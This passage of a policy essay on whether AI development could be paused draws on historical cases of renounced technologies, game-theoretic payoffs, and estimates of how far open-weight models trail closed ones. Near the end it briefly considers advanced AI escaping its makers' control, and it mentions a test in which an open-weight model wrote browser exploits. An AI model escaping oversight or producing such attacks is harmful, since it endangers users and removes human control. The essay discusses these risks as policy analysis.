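Distance and much greater strength than one's neighbours both lengthen W. An ally or another weapon can hold off an attack in the meantime. Inspection helps too. Brazil, for example, would probably learn of an Argentine bomb programme years before Argentina had a bomb. An actor can also shorten R by keeping the people and materials it would need to start again. South Africa kept its enriched uranium, and the Tokugawa kept gunsmiths and a Dutch trading post. The Ming court, by contrast, broke up its ships and dismissed their crews, which made it much harder to start again.

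However, a short R can frighten other states. The laboratories that the United States kept for defensive research would have helped it restart its weapons program, but they also made it easier for Soviet officials to believe that the program had never stopped. A short R is also less useful if rivals can see the work begin, because they may attack before the actor has finished reversing course, as the bombing of Iran suggests.

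When weapons improve quickly, a country that has restricted them gets less warning of a rival's advances. It also needs longer to catch up, unless it can buy modern weapons abroad, as Japan could. A matchlock from 1615 was still serviceable a century later, whereas the smoothbore muskets that Japan began mass-producing in 1855 were out of date within a decade.

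## What the cases imply for AI

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the weapons cases into the debate about AI with an essay in Wired in April 2000. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions and proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

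Joy's main evidence that this could work was the American renunciation of biological weapons, which he called "a shining example". Like Meselson, he thought American research would have made the weapons easier for others to copy. The argument fits AI fairly well, because training a leading model is very expensive and copying the finished file costs almost nothing. But in praising the renunciation, Joy left out the secret Soviet programme, which Yeltsin had admitted eight years earlier.

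Joy did see that AI would be harder to police than the older weapons, because governments had developed those in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing his three technologies for profit. Inspectors would have to look inside firms and computer networks, compromising some privacy and trade secrets, and their job would be harder the more a forbidden project resembled a legitimate one. A month later the philosopher Max More replied in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy's ideas about relinquishment were unrealistic and ignored earlier thinking on the subject.

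### What AI lacks

Maas collected his cases partly to answer this kind of pessimism, but in his Verfassungsblog essay he is cautious about applying them to AI. The technologies that individual countries abandoned often required many steps before anyone knew whether they would be profitable, and yielded nothing useful to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution owned the whole project, or the public disliked it. Maas thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made joint weapons bans possible. He concludes that history offers no blueprint, but that restraint is worth studying as a backup.

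The commercial difference has grown since he wrote in 2022. A nuclear-powered aircraft would have earned nothing until it flew, whereas AI companies sell each model while they train the next. Also, no single office could end AI research the way a few Ming officials ended the treasure fleets.

Maas's examples include AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. Maas also suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured a different approach. DARPA seems to have acted more out of disappointment than caution, and nobody decided to delay neural networks. Both cases date from when AI did not work very well, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone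 would drop it now.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the obvious option of slowing it down. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, gene drives and a vaccine against strep A. American regulators barred human trials of that vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different governments have often settled on similar limits without a treaty. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

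Most of these examples are weak for the same reason as geoengineering and nuclear power, since a country that develops a strep vaccine gains no power over one that doesn't. Her argument about the structure of the competition is stronger. To see the logic of selection against restraint, suppose that two players each choose whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up poorer than if neither had.

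Grace then adds a chance, p, that building the technology destroys everything both players own. One player's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

With p at 50 per cent, each player does best to copy the other, as Grace points out. With the same payoffs, building is worthwhile against a rival that holds back only if p is below 45 per cent, and against a rival that builds only if p is below 90 per cent. The game is therefore an ordinary arms race when p is below 45 per cent, and nobody should build when p is above 90 per cent.

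Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. At those odds her payoffs produce an arms race. But she made up the payoffs for illustration, and most people would think extinction much worse than losing to a rival. If the loss from a catastrophe is L instead of 10, a player should hold back alongside a cautious rival once p exceeds 9/(10 + L). When p is 5 per cent, L has to be more than 170, or 17 times the loss from being beaten, and many people would put it higher.

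Raising L does not change the other boundary. Against a rival that is already building, holding back is still better only if p is above 90 per cent, because in this game the rival's attempt exposes both players to the full risk. The model therefore supports a mutual halt much more than a lone one. Grace also tries a richer version in which a cautious developer's safety work partly protects its rival. If the rival uses that work, it can be best to go slowly while the rival races, even when unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom.

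Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected attempts at regulation to fail because people like economic growth and new medicines. He also expected such attempts to turn AI researchers against people who worry about safety. Grace answers that many AI researchers share the worry and don't want to destroy the world either. Another objection is that if training stops while factories keep making chips, the first developer to resume can jump a long way at once, so the pause could end in a more sudden advance than the one it interrupted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, a developer resuming after a year's pause could draw on about two and a half times as much computing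 power as before.

In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, joined thousands of others in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public wanted it. The same year, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argued that physical limits and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop and in what order, so resistance can only delay them. They pointed out that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone patents on the same day. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal would have changed little, but much weaker evidence that a law binding every inventor would have changed little. Even if resistance can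 only delay a technology, many supporters of a pause would be content with a delay.

### How long a lead would last

A developer or country that stopped advancing its AI would stay ahead until its rivals caught up, so the size of its lead roughly indicates how much warning it would have. The best figures on such leads compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two types is also a rough guide to the American lead over China.

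*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

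Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap because it compares models only on cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a larger gap on the eight with private questions, perhaps because developers can train their models on questions like the public ones.

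| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

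In Japan, 193 years passed between the siege of Osaka in 1615 and the Phaeton's arrival at Nagasaki, more than 700 times as long as Raschka's 93 days.

The true American lead is probably longer than three months, since companies have unreleased models that may have reached these scores earlier, as Raschka notes. Followers may also learn from the leaders' published work and from their models' answers, in which case they would slow down if the leaders stopped. But a rival can do harm without catching up. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

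A single company has much less time, because its nearest rivals are other companies with closed models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 23 October. By 11 November another Anthropic model had set a new record. If OpenAI had stopped work in October, it would have lost its share of first place in under three weeks.

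The other half of the restated hypothesis is the time an actor needs to reverse course, and AI developers could do this faster than the Ming court. A company that stopped training but kept its staff, chips and unreleased models could start again in days. The longer it waited, the more it would have to catch up, especially if rivals used their better models to speed up their own research. On these figures, the United States could probably stop for a few months without falling too far behind, but a stop of several years would require other countries to stop too.

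### Pausing and switching off

If developers stopped training more capable models, people could go on using the existing ones. Similarly, smiths in Tokugawa Japan kept making guns and farmers kept firing them, though the design did not advance. Nobody there tried to take away a technology that the whole economy depended on, and the armies' guns were mostly idle during the long peace.

The closest Japanese parallel to switching off AI is the licensing of farmers' guns, which drove some farmers who depended on guns to buy them in secret. Dependence on AI is likely to be much broader. The British government is bringing data centres under the security rules that cover essential services such as health, energy and water. An essay from the Oxford Internet Institute presents American restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a warning to Europe against relying on technology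 it does not control.

Dependence would make AI harder to restrict even without rivals, because a government that switched off AI systems would hurt its own hospitals and businesses the same day. It might not be able to switch off open-weight models at all. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, without any signal. Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban include large, visible equipment, which is needed to train a leading model but not to run the cassava model. A government that thinks it may want to restrict a system therefore has good reason to decide whether to do so before companies release it.

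### Substitutes for distance

AI developers have no equivalent of the sea that protected Japan, so lasting restraint would need some other protection. The United States has an advantage in chips. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. Yet Chinese companies, with a seventh as much, have produced a model only about three months behind the best public American ones. A shortage of chips limits how many models a country can train and how many copies it can run, which may matter a great deal in a crisis. But the American advantage in chips has not given the United States a long lead in the quality of models. Denying chips to China also gives it a reason to build its own, and makes it harder to persuade China that a proposed joint pause is not a trick.

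A verified agreement would remove more of the danger. Mutual inspection has worked for Argentina and Brazil, whereas the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. AI is easier to inspect than germs in one respect, since large data centres are hard to hide and few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the chips that train a new model are also used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to count the chips and also learn what they were computing, a difficulty Joy foresaw.

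Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that would require governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and forbid training runs above a fixed size. The registration threshold would cover many universities and small firms. The institute set it that low because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Inspection would therefore be far more intrusive than in any nuclear agreement.

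If a developer held back, a government could also protect it by imposing the same limits on all its domestic competitors. The shogunate's supremacy over the domains had a comparable effect, since no lord had to fear that a neighbour would arm first. The American government has recently done nearly the opposite. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI quickly signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not whether to build one, but it suggests that a government competing with foreign powers may punish a cautious company.

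### Restraint in 2026

AI companies have weakened their own promises to stop. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with a narrower one, to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models.

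This comes close to writing the insulation hypothesis into company policy. Anthropic made its original promise when it was small and its models were far less capable, and revised it as competition grew and stopping became a real possibility. Other motives, such as meeting investors' expectations, could have led to the same change.

The companies have been more willing to keep dangerous findings secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that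 slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, which supports that view and means that secrecy will probably protect the public only briefly. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cryptography, as they do in cybersecurity, one of them might find the same flaws around the middle of 2027, or later if the unreleased models were well ahead of the public ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of that year. The restated hypothesis implies that the lead should be used to replace what an attacker could exploit.

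Governments have so far proposed rules for building AI more safely. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants countries to agree on while it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should be kept out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

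None of this would require anyone to stop. Burnham's announcement also leaves open who would choose the experts and whether they could enter another country's laboratories. Still, a stop that rivals can trust would need incident reports and outside checks first, so the compact could be a step towards one. The matter is somewhat urgent because Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute knows of no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems.

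### Where the Japanese analogy misleads

People who hope for an AI pause can read too much into Japan's example. The shogunate had little desire for better guns, whereas AI developers badly want better models, their customers pay for them, and several competitors are only weeks behind. A government that froze AI today would also fall behind within a year, far sooner than Japan did. Japan's ban on large ships is a sounder example of restraint, but it depended on one regime that could punish every shipyard in the country, and no authority has such power over the world's AI developers.

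People who think an AI pause is hopeless can also read too much into Japan's case. A better musket mainly endangered the enemy, so a country that refused it was at a disadvantage against countries that had it. If advanced AI could escape its makers' control, a rival that rushed ahead would also endanger itself, which would give it a selfish reason to slow down. The European princes Diamond describes had no such reason. How much this matters depends on how likely a loss of control is and on whether leaders believe in the risk, and they currently disagree about both.

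A pause would also not have to last as long as the Tokugawa peace, because its purpose would be to gain time for safety research. Grace criticises the habit of treating a delay as worthless because it can't last forever. The naval powers kept their battleship limits for less than 15 years, but AI safety researchers would regard 15 years as a very long time.
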